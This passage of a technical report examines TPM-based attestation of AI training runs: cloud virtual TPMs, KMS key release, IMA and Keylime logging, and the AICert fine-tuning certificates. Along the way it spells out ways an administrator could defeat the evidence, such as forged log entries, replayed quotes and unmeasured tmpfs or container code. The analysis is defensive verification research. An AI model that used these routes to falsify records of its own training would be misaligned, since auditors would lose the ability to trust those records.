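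A matching attestation document identifies the image that started, but an approved image may still let an administrator log in and change the job. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* therefore recommends that customers remove all interactive access, block network access with a firewall, make all storage read-only and accept only authenticated, logged commands. AWS publishes a sample image of this kind, but *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* makes customers responsible for the configuration.

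Even a strict image needs a way to send the training job's checkpoints out, and the verifier should examine it. If the image allows no logins and starts the training program automatically, the evidence supports the first two of the eight claims, about the startup software and the training program. It also covers any settings inside the image, but not training data that the program fetches later from a network or another disk.

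### Releasing a key only to an approved image

A verifier who examines a document after the run can only object to what has already happened. A key service can instead prevent an unapproved image from starting the job at all. The owner of a dataset encrypts it with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). The policy on that second key contains the approved PCR values. The exchange has four steps:

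1. The instance creates a key pair and gets an attestation document that contains the public key.
2. It sends the document and the encrypted data key to KMS.
3. KMS checks the document and compares its PCR values with the policy.
4. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the instance's public key.

An administrator who intercepts the reply cannot read it without the instance's private key. The example policy in AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* requires PCR 4 to match a single value, and a request without an attestation document fails. KMS also records the PCR value in AWS's activity log with each request. An auditor could later use this log, which the developer does not write, to see when the approved image requested the key.

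This protection depends on who controls the key policy. If a customer creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the customer's account full access, including decryption without attestation. Even a strict policy is weak evidence if the developer can edit it, so the key should belong to someone else, such as the data's supplier or an auditor. AWS also lets outside key services check the attestation documents themselves, although these services still rely on Amazon's signature.

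The method also requires the key's owner to control something the job needs. A hospital can refuse to release patient records to an unapproved image, but a developer with its own unencrypted copy of a dataset can train on it anywhere. Key release is therefore not evidence that the account includes all training. Release is also irreversible, and once the approved image has the data key, only the image's own design prevents it from passing the data on.

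### Azure and Google

Microsoft's Trusted Launch is the default for new Azure virtual machines of the current type, Generation 2. Microsoft says that the virtual TPM runs in a secure environment that no virtual machine can reach, and that it measures the whole startup from the UEFI firmware to the drivers. Its certificates chain to a root certificate that Microsoft owns and publishes in its *Trusted launch FAQs*. Azure also manages the file that stores each machine's Secure Boot keys. Trusted Launch protects the operating system disk but not data disks, so it does not cover a training program stored on a data disk.

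Azure's standard check is a health monitor for the customer. Microsoft Defender for Cloud compares the boot log with a trusted baseline and raises a medium-severity alert if they differ. The check fails whenever Secure Boot is off, but Microsoft advises customers to turn it off when they install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, on Linux distributions other than Ubuntu. A GPU machine set up this way fails even if all its software is in order, so an outside verifier would do better to examine the TPM quote directly.

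Google's Shielded VM runs firmware that Google builds and signs. According to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*, PCR 0 covers only the firmware's version, the memory encryption technology in use and a separator. A customer can therefore tell when the version changes but does not get a hash of the code. AWS offers slightly less, since NitroTPM's constants stay the same even when the version changes.

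Google takes its reference values from a machine's first boot, as NVIDIA's cluster controller does. On Linux, later boots pass Google's monitor if their PCRs 4 and 7 match that baseline. Anyone with the right permission can replace the baseline with the latest boot, though Google logs the change. A pass therefore means little to an outsider who has not seen the log or compared PCR 4 with an independent value.

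The outsider also needs to know that the quote came from Google's virtual TPM. The customer can retrieve the public signing key through a Google Cloud interface, but only with permission on the account. The key may come without a certificate, since the certificate field can be empty according to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference entry for this request. Without a certificate, the outsider needs access to the interface or has to accept the developer's word about the key. Google runs a service that verifies quotes, but only for confidential virtual machines that use AMD's SEV technology, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.

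For an outside verifier, AWS's scheme is the most useful of these because the reference values exist before the first boot and cover every file in the image. But dm-verity is a standard part of Linux, so a developer could build a similar image for Azure or Google and give the verifier the quotes to check. In all three schemes, the provider could still forge the evidence. Confidential virtual machines reduce the need to trust the provider. On Azure, for example, Microsoft includes a report from the processor hardware with the virtual TPM's evidence.

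### Which accelerator instances have a virtual TPM

AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the supported instance types, all of them virtual machines. Microsoft publishes a similar list, while Google's overview gives a general rule and its exceptions.

| Scheme | Accelerator instances with support | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| AWS NitroTPM | P5 types (H100 and H200), P6-B200, P6-B300, G4dn to G7e, Trn2, Inf1, Inf2 | P4 types (A100), Trn1 |
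| Azure Trusted Launch | Most of the NC, ND and NV families | NDasrA100_v4, NDm_A100_v4, the original NC and NV series |
| Google Shielded VM | Virtual machines in general, and A4X bare metal | Other bare-metal accelerator servers |

The A100 has no confidential mode, so its users most need evidence from the host. Yet AWS excludes its A100 instances from virtual TPM support, and Azure excludes the two A100 series it designed for large training runs. Google's rule has no exception for A100 virtual machines. On AWS and Azure, a virtual TPM is mainly useful for newer NVIDIA GPUs with confidential mode switched off, smaller GPUs, and Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. None of these schemes measures the accelerator's own firmware.

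### What Amazon has proved about its hypervisor

The hypervisor runs beneath everything the customer measures. A flaw in it might let one customer's virtual machine read or change another's memory. AWS says that typical commercial hypervisors also give administrators full access, but that its own staff can use only a restricted set of commands. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) attributes this limit partly to hardware and software that provide no way to log in, and partly to contract terms and logs.

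In 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program with much stronger evidence behind it that runs beneath the main hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must now send a request to the engine to access a virtual machine's memory or processor state. The engine checks every request. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this split made the engine small enough to verify.

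AWS's engineers wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every logical step. The definitions and proofs were about 260,000 lines long in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and had reached 330,000 by the 2026 release. The proofs show that the verified operations follow their specification, always finish and never make memory errors such as writing outside a buffer. They also show that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged.

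The proof of confidentiality uses a property called noninterference. Write *s* ~ *t* if an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart. The property is then

if *s* ~ *t*, then step(*s*) ~ step(*t*)

for every step the system can take. Imagine two machines whose visible registers both hold 0, while their hidden registers hold 0 and 1. A program that copies the hidden value into the visible register makes the machines distinguishable, so it breaks the property and leaks the secret. The engine's proof rules out such leaks, apart from information that the design deliberately allows a virtual machine to release.

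These results could support two of the claims about training. If other virtual machines cannot alter the host's copy of the weights, the checkpoint is more likely to have come from the declared program. Preventing them from reading that copy also closes one route for stealing the weights. However, the engine runs only on instances with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and none of the accelerator types on the NitroTPM list uses that processor.

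The proof would also have to cover more before it could establish much about a GPU server. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, report that it covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, power control, and part of memory-fault handling. They have yet to cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs.

Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, so a customer must also trust both. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the wider Nitro design in 2023, before AWS released the engine. Even after a full inspection, a customer could not confirm remotely that a server was running the verified version, because the attestation document contains no measurement of the hypervisor.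 AWS would also still control the signing key, so the proof does not protect a regulator who suspects AWS of helping a developer falsify its evidence.

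## Recording the programs that run after startup with IMA and Keylime

Many training servers run ordinary Linux from a writable disk rather than a sealed image. Measured boot stops recording once the kernel has started. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues the record by hashing files as the machine runs or opens them. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, can collect these records from many servers and check them.

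### How IMA makes an entry

IMA follows a list of rules that the administrator loads into the kernel. The kernel's documentation, *ima policy* (2008), gives the format of a rule as an action followed by conditions. The action *measure* records a file, and *dont_measure* skips it. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* contains a sample policy with three measuring rules:

- `func=BPRM_CHECK` applies when the kernel starts a program.
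- `func=FILE_MMAP mask=MAY_EXEC` applies when a program maps a file into memory as executable code, as happens when it loads a shared library.
- `func=MODULE_CHECK uid=0` applies when root, the Linux administrator account, loads a kernel module such as a device driver.

When someone starts a program, the kernel looks for a matching rule. If it finds one, it hashes the whole file, adds an entry to the log, extends PCR 10 with a hash of that entry, and then runs the program. Keylime's sample log includes this entry for systemd, the first program that most Linux systems run:

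| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Register | 10 |
| Hash of the entry | 3d1452eb1fcbe51ad137f3fc21d3cf4a7c2e625b |
| Entry format | ima-ng |
| Hash of the file | sha1:a212d835ca43d7deedd4ee806898e77eab53dafa |
| File name | /usr/lib/systemd/systemd |

The entry's hash covers the file's hash and name, so relabeling an entry breaks the replay, unlike in the firmware's event log. But the entry omits the time, the user and the program's command-line arguments, so two training jobs with different learning rates on the command line leave identical entries.

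The sample log uses SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. A dishonest developer could prepare such a pair, get the harmless program approved and run the other. A verifier should require SHA-256 file hashes, which Keylime expects on newer systems.

### Replaying the log

A verifier replays the IMA log for PCR 10 just as it replays the boot log for other registers. PCR 10 has no single correct value, because programs and drivers do not always load in the same order. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting an application and the system beneath it, gets a predictable value only by building every needed module into the kernel and loading none later.

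A replay can detect a deleted entry, as an example with the toy hash, which divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, shows. Suppose the entry hashes are 25 for a summary of the boot registers, 31 for a forbidden program and 52 for a library. The register goes from 00 to 25, then 09, then 79. If the administrator deletes the forbidden program's entry, the replay ends at 30 instead of 79 and fails.

Adding an entry is much easier. The administrator can send the TPM a hash of 64 for a program that never ran and add a matching line to the log. The register changes from 79 to 10, and the replay also ends at 10, so it passes. Since the TPM accepts measurements from any program, Keylime warns that a verifier cannot distinguish an invented IMA entry from a real one. It treats this as harmless in ordinary use, where the purpose is to detect unauthorised files.

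A training claim is different because the developer may want to show that an approved program did run. The log is good evidence that no unapproved file ran, within the limits of the rules, but weak evidence that the declared program did the training. Without forging anything, the developer could start the approved program and stop it a second later, and the log would contain the same entry as if the program had run for three months.

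*PRA-TLS* has a partial remedy. A small monitoring program hashes the application's code each time a verifier asks, combines the hash with the verifier's nonce and includes the result in a TPM quote. Linux access controls prevent other programs from using the TPM. Establishing a connection this way took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection, which would be a small delay for a check every few minutes. But the design depends on a trustworthy kernel and monitoring program, and an administrator who can replace them could defeat it.

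### How Keylime checks a cluster

Keylime has three main components, which the Linux vendor SUSE (2025) describes in a guide to its own version. An agent on each server sends the evidence. A registrar on another machine confirms that the server's attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. A verifier, also on a separate machine, requests evidence repeatedly and judges it.

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes how, in each round, the verifier requests a fresh quote and the agent returns it with the boot log and the IMA log. The verifier then checks both logs against the quote and its policy. The verifier does not need to trust the agent, because if the agent shortens a log, that log will no longer match the quote.

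Repeated rounds also narrow down when the server first used each file, which the log doesn't record. If an entry is absent at 14:00 and present at 14:01, the server first used that file between those times.

The kernel's IMA policy determines which files enter the log, and the verifier's runtime policy determines which entries are acceptable. The runtime policy lists the approved hashes for each path, and it can contain patterns for paths to ignore and public keys for signed files. An outside verifier has to examine both policies, because skipping a directory in the kernel's policy has much the same effect as ignoring it in the runtime policy.

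Keylime provides a tool that builds a runtime policy from a disk's files or from a repository of RPM packages, the format Red Hat and SUSE use. The tool makes reference values for standard Linux software much easier to obtain than those for firmware, because an auditor can download the packages from the distributor and calculate the expected hashes without the developer's help. The developer's own training code is not in any public repository, so the auditor has to get it from the developer and read it before approving its hash.

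### What happens when a server fails

The Keylime project suggests a simple test in which the user runs an unapproved script as root. In the project's example, the verifier reports one file missing from the allowlist and 781 good entries, marks the server as failed and stops requesting evidence. The verifier's record can be specific enough to help an investigator. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test on roadside traffic equipment in which a protected file was modified. The verifier's next record listed the cause as a file not in the allowlist.

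When a server fails attestation, Keylime can also revoke its keys for network or disk encryption, which isolates the server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) used Keylime this way, and Keylime detected an unapproved script in under one second.

Automatic isolation is less attractive during a large training run because the GPUs exchange results at every step, so removing one server can stop all the GPUs. An operator may prefer an alert, but if Keylime stops collecting evidence after a failure, the record has a gap until someone enrols the server again. An auditor should ask what caused each gap and treat a long one as time in which any program could have run.

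An auditor may examine a training run long after the verifier checked the evidence. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing that evidence so that an auditor can replay the checks. With the original quotes and logs, the auditor can apply a stricter policy than the developer used. The auditor still needs to know who ran the verifier, because a developer who controls it also chooses the nonces.

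Keylime's verifier normally starts each exchange, so every server has to accept incoming connections. Many companies object to this on security grounds, and Keylime's developers have worked on a push version, in which the server contacts the verifier. The server then controls when evidence arrives, so the verifier needs a deadline after which it treats a missing report as a failure.

### Security flaws in Keylime

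The flaw CVE-2025-1057 affected the registrar. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists version 7.12.0 as affected and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation and a partial technical impact. Red Hat's *Rebase keylime in RHEL 9.7 to at least 7.12.x* reports a fix in version 7.12.1.

Another flaw is more damaging to evidence about training. According to its *Threat Model*, Keylime relies on a fresh nonce in every quote to prevent replay. But Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, a copy of a security advisory, describes a version with a hardcoded nonce. The attacker in the advisory has root access to a monitored machine, as a developer's administrator normally does. With that version, the administrator could save quotes while the server was in an approved state, run something else and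 answer later requests with the saved quotes.

An auditor with stored evidence can check for this by confirming that the nonces differ from one round to the next and that the TPM's clock readings in the quotes advance at the same rate as real time.

### What a training job leaves in the log

Most training jobs are Python programs that call compiled libraries, which send work to the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. Keylime's sample policy covers some of these layers better than others. The middle column of this table shows the coverage that follows from the policy's rules, and the last column shows the effect of adding a rule to measure every file that root reads.

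| Part of the job | Sample policy | With files read by root |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter on the server's disk | Measured | Measured |
| Script that the user runs directly | Measured | Measured |
| Script that the user passes to Python | Not measured | Measured if root runs the job |
| Imported Python files | Not measured | Measured if root runs the job |
| Shared libraries, including PyTorch's and CUDA's | Measured | Measured |
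| Anything inside a typical container | Not measured | Not measured |
| NVIDIA kernel module | Measured | Measured |
| GPU code compiled during the run | Not measured | At most as a saved file |
| Model files and datasets | Not measured | Measured if root runs the job |

If a user runs *train.py* directly, the kernel executes it as a program and IMA hashes it. If the user types *python train.py*, the kernel executes the interpreter, which reads the script as an ordinary file. The log contains the interpreter's hash in both cases but the script's hash only in the first. It also lacks the hashes of imported files, however the job starts, and these files usually contain most of the training code.

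Containers leave an even larger gap. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and Linux typically uses overlayfs to combine the container's layers into a single file system. Keylime's sample policy excludes overlayfs, with a comment that users of containers almost always want to ignore these files. If a training job runs in a container with its own copy of Python, the log may include the NVIDIA driver and the software that started the container, but not Python or PyTorch. Such a log could pass every check yet provide almost no evidence for the second of the eight claims, that a named training program ran.

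Removing the exclusion brings container files into the log, but entries from every container on the server then share a single list. Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, separate them with IMA namespaces, which keep a separate record for each container. They integrate the method into an existing attestation framework, so a customer can check one container and its dependencies without seeing other customers' programs. They report fast verification regardless of the number of containers. They designed the method for privacy between customers, but the same separation would let an auditor examine a training container without learning what else the company runs.

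GPU code is harder to record. Training software often generates code for the GPU during the run, to suit the model's dimensions. This code passes through ordinary memory to the driver, and the main processor never executes it, so none of the three measuring rules applies. If the software saves the compiled code to a file for later use, IMA could measure the file when a program reads it, but only if a rule covers reads.

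PyTorch's compiler can also build small libraries for the CPU, and these do trigger the rule for executable mappings if they are on a measured file system. Their hashes may be unknown in advance, in which case the verifier raises an alarm. An operator can prevent this by excluding the compiler's directory, but then anyone who can write to that directory can put other programs there without raising an alarm. Compiling everything beforehand and approving the results is safer, but practical only if the model's dimensions and compiler settings stay fixed.

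### Measuring every file that is read

A rule for reads would capture Python scripts, configuration files and model weights. Linux has a built-in policy of this kind, which SUSE's guide describes turning on with the option *ima_policy=tcb*. The guide warns that this policy monitors many files and creates long logs, and recommends a custom policy instead.

Sources disagree about how much measuring files slows the system. The 2019 bare-metal study measured all executed files and all files that root read while compiling the Linux kernel, a job that opens many small files. It found no noticeable slowdown, even when the whole job ran as root. Researchers at the University of Illinois expected a rule that measures file reads to be unmanageable and to make performance unbearable.

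The type of job probably explains much of the difference. IMA hashes a whole file the first time a matching rule applies to it, even if the program needs only a small part. At an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 500-gigabyte checkpoint would take 250 seconds, and hashing a 20-terabyte dataset would take nearly three hours if one server had to do all of it. Hashing source code would take almost no time. A sensible rule for a training server would therefore measure reads of scripts and settings, and leave large data files to software that can hash them in pieces.

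An IMA policy that covers only files read by root does not record a job that runs under an ordinary account, and the administrator chooses the account. A verifier should therefore ask for a rule that covers the account that runs the training.

### The University of Illinois experiments

Nicholas Wang, one of the Illinois researchers, wrote to the Linux kernel's integrity mailing list in February 2025 about experiments with IMA and Keylime in a simulated deployment. The project appears to have led to *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a case study of Keylime that Ruffin, Wang and colleagues published later that year. *PRA-TLS* cites this case study.

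Operating system updates can cause false alarms in any Keylime deployment. An update replaces an approved program with a version whose hash is not yet in the runtime policy, so the first use of the new version looks like an attack. If an update reaches every server in a 1,000-server cluster before the verifier has the new hashes, all of them could fail attestation.

An operator can prevent this by holding new packages in a local repository, calculating their hashes with Keylime's policy tool, and sending the new policy to the verifier before updating the servers. An outside verifier should repeat the calculation with packages from the distributor, because a developer who controls the local repository could add an altered program and have its hash approved automatically.

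File signatures are another way to avoid these alarms. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 includes signatures for individual files in its packages, and the verifier can accept any file with a valid signature from Red Hat. According to Keylime, signatures do not protect against renaming a file or replacing it with an older signed version. They also provide little evidence about the training code if the developer holds the signing key.

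Wang described two ways to avoid detection, both of which work because IMA records a file only once. In one, an attacker runs a program from a path that the runtime policy excludes, so Keylime ignores IMA's record of it. The attacker then moves the program to a monitored path on the same file system and runs it again. IMA has already measured the file and does not record it again, so Keylime raises no alarm until the server restarts.

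The other involves an old version of a program. Wang (2025) reported a test in which the log contained entries for a vulnerable program and its updated replacement at the same path. When the researchers restored the vulnerable version and ran it, no third entry appeared, even when the file system treated the restored copy as a new file.

Something like this second case can happen in training. Suppose a developer runs version A of a program that IMA measures, then version B, then A again. The log shows A followed by B, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that B ran until the end. Periodic quotes do not help, because they show only when each version first ran. To prevent this, the operator can empty the log by restarting the server before the run, and the verifier can refuse to approve more than one version of each training file.

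Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that developers had discussed making the kernel remeasure files after a set period, perhaps by storing a timestamp with each file's status. Nobody had submitted the code, and she invited the researchers to submit it. IMA has never guaranteed that a file stays at the same path, because its purpose is to record what a process reads, wherever the file is. The kernel developers also acknowledged that IMA still lacked a good way to detect a return to an old version.

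Zohar pointed to a set of changes by Mickaël Salaün, accepted for Linux 6.14, that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether it may run a script. A related change makes IMA measure the script during this check, even if the user passed it to the interpreter as an argument. Each interpreter has to request the check, so a recent kernel is not enough. An auditor who relies on this feature should confirm that the approved build of Python requests it for every imported file as well as the main script.

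### File systems and code outside the log

Keylime's sample policy skips several file systems. Some of these exclusions are reasonable, such as */proc*, where the kernel presents information about running processes and users cannot store programs. But the policy also skips tmpfs, which holds ordinary files in memory and starts empty at each boot. A developer could copy an altered Python interpreter into a tmpfs directory and run it from there, and IMA would not record it under the sample policy.

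A stricter policy can measure programs on tmpfs, but the verifier has to know that the server used that policy. A copy of the policy file is weak evidence that the server used it, because the administrator writes the policy. If the policy is part of a startup image that measured boot covers, and the image gives administrators no way to change it, the boot measurements identify the policy that IMA followed.

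Rules about files cannot cover code that exists only in memory. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal to detect cheating in Linux games, states that IMA measures files when a program invokes them but does not measure memory that changes after launch. Its tests confirmed that the IMA log does not show code that one process injects into another. A dishonest administrator can inject code into a training job in the same way.

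Legitimate jobs also run code that has no file of its own. Python can execute text received over a network, and some common formats for saved models can contain instructions that run when Python loads them. If IMA's policy has a rule for file reads, IMA will record the hash of such a model file, but an auditor who treats the file as plain data will miss the code inside. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem.

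### Using a locked image instead

With a read-only image, IMA needs to record much less than it does on an ordinary server. If the image uses dm-verity, its root hash covers every Python file and library inside it, however Python loads them. An attacker cannot move a program within the image or restore an old version. The operator can then configure IMA to skip the image's file system and record executable files from everywhere else. IMA's log should be nearly empty in normal operation, so an auditor can ask about each entry.

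Even a locked Python interpreter can run a script from a writable disk or a network without leaving an entry in the IMA log, unless IMA also measures the files that programs read. The image should therefore start the training program with a fixed command and keep writable directories off Python's import path.

The main drawback is the difficulty of updates. On SUSE Linux Micro, a system designed to change only through complete updates, even installing Keylime's agent requires a special update command and a restart. On a training cluster with a dm-verity image, a one-line correction to the training code requires a new image, new reference values and a restart of every server that uses it. Engineers who change their code several times a day would find this hard to accept.

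IMA has a less rigid alternative called appraisal, in which the kernel checks a file against a stored hash before using it. The IMA documentation describes a setup phase called fix mode, in which the kernel creates or corrects the stored hashes. The kernel then checks files against those hashes in enforce mode. An administrator who can restart the server in fix mode can make the kernel accept an altered file. But the mode is set on the kernel command line, so a verifier can tell from the boot measurements which mode the server started in.

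For a long run with settled software, the locked image gives an outsider better evidence. The operator can save a checkpoint, restart the servers with a corrected image and resume the run. If the verifier requests a quote after each restart, it can identify the version of the training code that each part of the run started with, including any return to an earlier version.

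## Recording job settings, data and checkpoints in the TPM

A locked image can identify the training program, but datasets, base models and checkpoints are usually too large to include in it, and they change from one job to the next. A training service, the program that starts and supervises the job, can hash these files and extend a PCR with the hashes. One quote then covers both the startup software and the job's files.

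### Adding job data to a PCR

A simple job needs four hashes. Before training starts, the service hashes the configuration, the base model and the dataset manifest, a list of the data files and their hashes. When training ends, it hashes the final weights. The service sends each hash to the TPM with the same extend command that the firmware uses during startup, and adds a matching line to its own log. It then requests a quote over the job's registers and the boot registers. A verifier replays the service's log the same way it replays the firmware's.

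Recording these values needs no special software, since systemd includes a command-line tool that extends a register with any word the user types. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft specification for TPM makers, lets any software that can reach the TPM extend PCRs 0 to 15. Every register has an empty password, and the TPM must reject commands that would set another one. The TPM therefore cannot reserve a register for the training service, so the operating system has to stop other programs from extending the one that service uses.

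### How AICert certifies a fine-tuning job

AICert, the open-source software from Aguirre and Millet's project, applies this method to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It runs on an Azure virtual machine with a virtual TPM. The default machine type in Mithril Security's *AICert*, the project's manual, has an A100, so all the evidence has to come from the host. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the order of events:

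1. The developer's command starts a virtual machine from a fixed image, and startup fills the boot registers.
2. AICert's server program extends PCR 15 with a hash of its own certificate.
3. It hashes the base model and the other inputs, and extends PCR 14 with the results.
4. It builds a container with these inputs and fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
5. It hashes the outputs and extends PCR 8.
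6. It requests a quote over all the registers and returns it to the developer.

The certificate in PCR 15 belongs to the server's encrypted connection. Before sending a job, the developer's software retrieves a quote and compares the boot registers with the expected values. If the quote also contains the hash of the certificate, the server's end of the connection is inside the machine that produced the quote. Without that hash, an impostor could forward a genuine quote from one machine and run the job on another.

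Among the boot registers, PCR 4 identifies the unified kernel image. PCRs 12 and 13 must be zero, which rules out an outside command line and add-ons to the system. In the manual's sample, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 all have the value that results when the firmware adds only its separator, so they provide no information about firmware settings or drivers.

AICert both records and restricts the training data. The developer must name an exact version of the base model and dataset, and the training container has no network connection, so the job cannot fetch anything else while it runs. However, the sample configuration identifies both versions by SHA-1 hashes, which are unsafe against a dishonest developer.

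According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert's software compares the boot registers with known values, but the user has to check PCRs 8, 14 and 15 by hand. The software also checks the identity of four containers, including Axolotl's. Locally saved containers lack the digest that a registry normally provides, so AICert identifies them by Docker's image ID, which stays the same when a saved copy is reloaded. It compares each ID with a list made when the disk image was built.

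AICert's figure for compute comes from the training program, so it supports the claim about compute only as far as the verifier trusts that program. Mithril Security considers the figure more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time. That is reasonable if the developer is honest, but the cruder method is more useful to a verifier who suspects under-reporting, because it gives an upper limit. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ in a day, whatever number the program reports.

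The project appears to be inactive. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last code change on 25 June 2024, four weeks before the public announcement, and had found no newer change by May 2025. H Company, a French developer of AI agents, bought Mithril Security that month. The developers had not marked the code as archived by then. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* still warns against production use and lists support for several GPUs and for other clouds as coming soon.

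### What the quote proves about the training

A TPM receives a short hash and has no access to the file, the GPU or the training program. If PCR 8 contains the hash of some weights, the quote proves that software on the machine submitted that hash before the TPM signed. It does not prove that the machine trained those weights, or even that it held them.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which tests a way of recording the actions of AI agents, illustrates this by accident. The researchers extended PCR 3 of a software TPM with a stand-in hash instead of measuring a real model, and the resulting quote had a valid signature. When they submitted a different stand-in, the check failed because the register no longer matched the reference value. The method worked as designed in both cases without a model to measure.

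To conclude that certain weights came from certain data, a verifier needs four premises:

1. The quote comes from a genuine TPM, and the boot registers identify the image that started.
2. Only the training service could extend the job's registers.
3. The service hashed the same bytes that the training program read and wrote.
4. Nothing else changed the data or the weights during the job.

The quote is evidence for the first premise. The second and third depend on what the image allows and how its programs behave, so an auditor has to read the code to check them. The fourth also depends on anything outside the image that can access the machine's memory, including the hypervisor and attached devices.

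On an ordinary Linux server, the second premise is false. An administrator could extend PCR 14 with the hash of a licensed dataset and PCR 8 with the hash of a model trained on pirated books. The TPM would sign both, and the evidence would look the same as evidence from an honest run. In a locked image, the administrator would first have to add a way to send those hashes, which would change PCR 4.

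Using separate registers for inputs and outputs also loses the order in which they were recorded. PCRs 8 and 14 would have the same final values if the service had submitted the hash of the weights first. AICert's code submits the inputs first, so a verifier who trusts the code can rely on that order. If the service extended a single register with every event, the signed value would depend on the order.

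Another option is to create a register with an access rule that lets only a program with a certain secret extend it. systemd supports extra registers, called NvPCRs, in a part of the TPM's storage where software can define new ones. However, the TPM's owner can delete such a register and create an identical empty one, so the secret has to be kept from the owner. This again requires a locked image, which would also protect an ordinary PCR.

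### AICert's claim of "irrefutable proof"

AICert's certificates prove a model's provenance only if the four premises hold, though both Mithril Security and Aguirre and Millet write that they provide "irrefutable proof." Microsoft runs the virtual TPM and could sign a false quote, so Mithril Security lists the cloud provider as trusted. A hidden flaw in AICert's server could also let it submit false hashes, and in either case the certificate would pass every check.

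AICert's users build the disk image themselves, and the build script also generates the expected measurements used as reference values. A verifier who suspects the developer therefore has to build the image from the public source code and check that the measurements agree.

An auditor also has to look for ways into the image. The firewall rules in the manual drop most traffic to and from the host, but they allow outgoing connections to an internal address through which Azure can deliver an administrator's commands if the machine runs Azure's management agent. If the image included that agent, a developer might be able to run their own program without changing any boot register. The rules also let the host connect to any address on the port for domain name lookups, a common route for smuggling data out.

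The AICert project's own statements about its limits are much more cautious than its slogan. Mithril Security says AICert does not inspect the training code or data for backdoors, and that outsiders need to inspect AICert itself. Aguirre and Millet add that no third party has audited it, that its robustness is untested, and that it works only with public data on Azure. They also say it does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets, which conflicts with their statement in the same article that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors.

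Millet's boldest claim in *AICert v1.0* is that developers can finally prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data, or on personal data without consent. The manual's own example shows why the certificate cannot prove this. It fine-tunes a version of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 2,000 examples. According to its name, that version had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. PCR 14 identifies the base model but records nothing about those tokens, so it would not show whether they included copyrighted text.

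If a customer trusts Microsoft, has built the image from source and has found no way to interfere with it, AICert's certificate still supports the first four claims about the fine-tuning job. These cover the startup software, the program, its inputs and its outputs. The certificate also gives some support to the fifth claim, that the weights came from the declared data, because the container had no other data. It cannot show that the account of the model's training is complete.

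### Which registers software can reset

The choice of register matters because software can clear some of them without restarting the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's draft sets these rules:

| PCR | What can reset it without a restart | Value after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | Nothing | Zero, though PCR 0 can start with a code for how startup began |
| 16 | Ordinary software | Zero |
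| 17 to 19 | A dynamic launch | All ones |
| 20 to 22 | A dynamic launch, or the system it started | All ones |
| 23 | Ordinary software | Zero |

tpm2-tools' *tpm2_pcrreset*, the manual for a common command-line tool, says that whether ordinary software can reset PCR 16 depends on the TPM's manufacturer. A training service should avoid both PCR 16 and PCR 23. If it used PCR 23, an administrator who could reach the TPM could run an undeclared job, reset the register and submit the hashes for a clean one.

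AICert's three registers are safe from this, but other software also uses them. GRUB writes to PCR 8, shim can use PCR 14 for its key list, and systemd uses PCR 15 for the identity of the machine and its file systems. AICert avoids GRUB by starting a unified kernel image directly. On other servers, the verifier needs a log of everything that extended the register, because the job entries alone will not reproduce its value.

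A restart erases all the job's entries from the TPM. The log may survive on disk, but a verifier can no longer check it against the TPM's registers, so an administrator could rewrite any part that an earlier quote does not cover. AICert avoids this problem because each job runs from start to finish without a restart. A training run that lasts for months will need restarts, because servers will fail and engineers will install updates.

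### A record that survives restarts

The record of a long training run needs to identify the data, link each checkpoint to the previous one, and include every interruption. The training service has to build this record, which the TPM can then sign.

For the data, the service can use a hash tree like the one that protects a dm-verity image. Suppose a dataset is split into 16,384 one-gigabyte files, called shards. The service hashes each shard and then combines the hashes in pairs, reaching a single root hash after 14 rounds. To prove that a shard was in the dataset, the developer gives an auditor the shard and 14 other hashes, totaling 448 bytes. The auditor can then recompute the root hash without seeing the rest of the data.

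The tree identifies the dataset but does not show which shards the program read. The service should therefore check each shard against the tree when the program loads it, and record which ones it used before each checkpoint. It can then add an entry to the chain:

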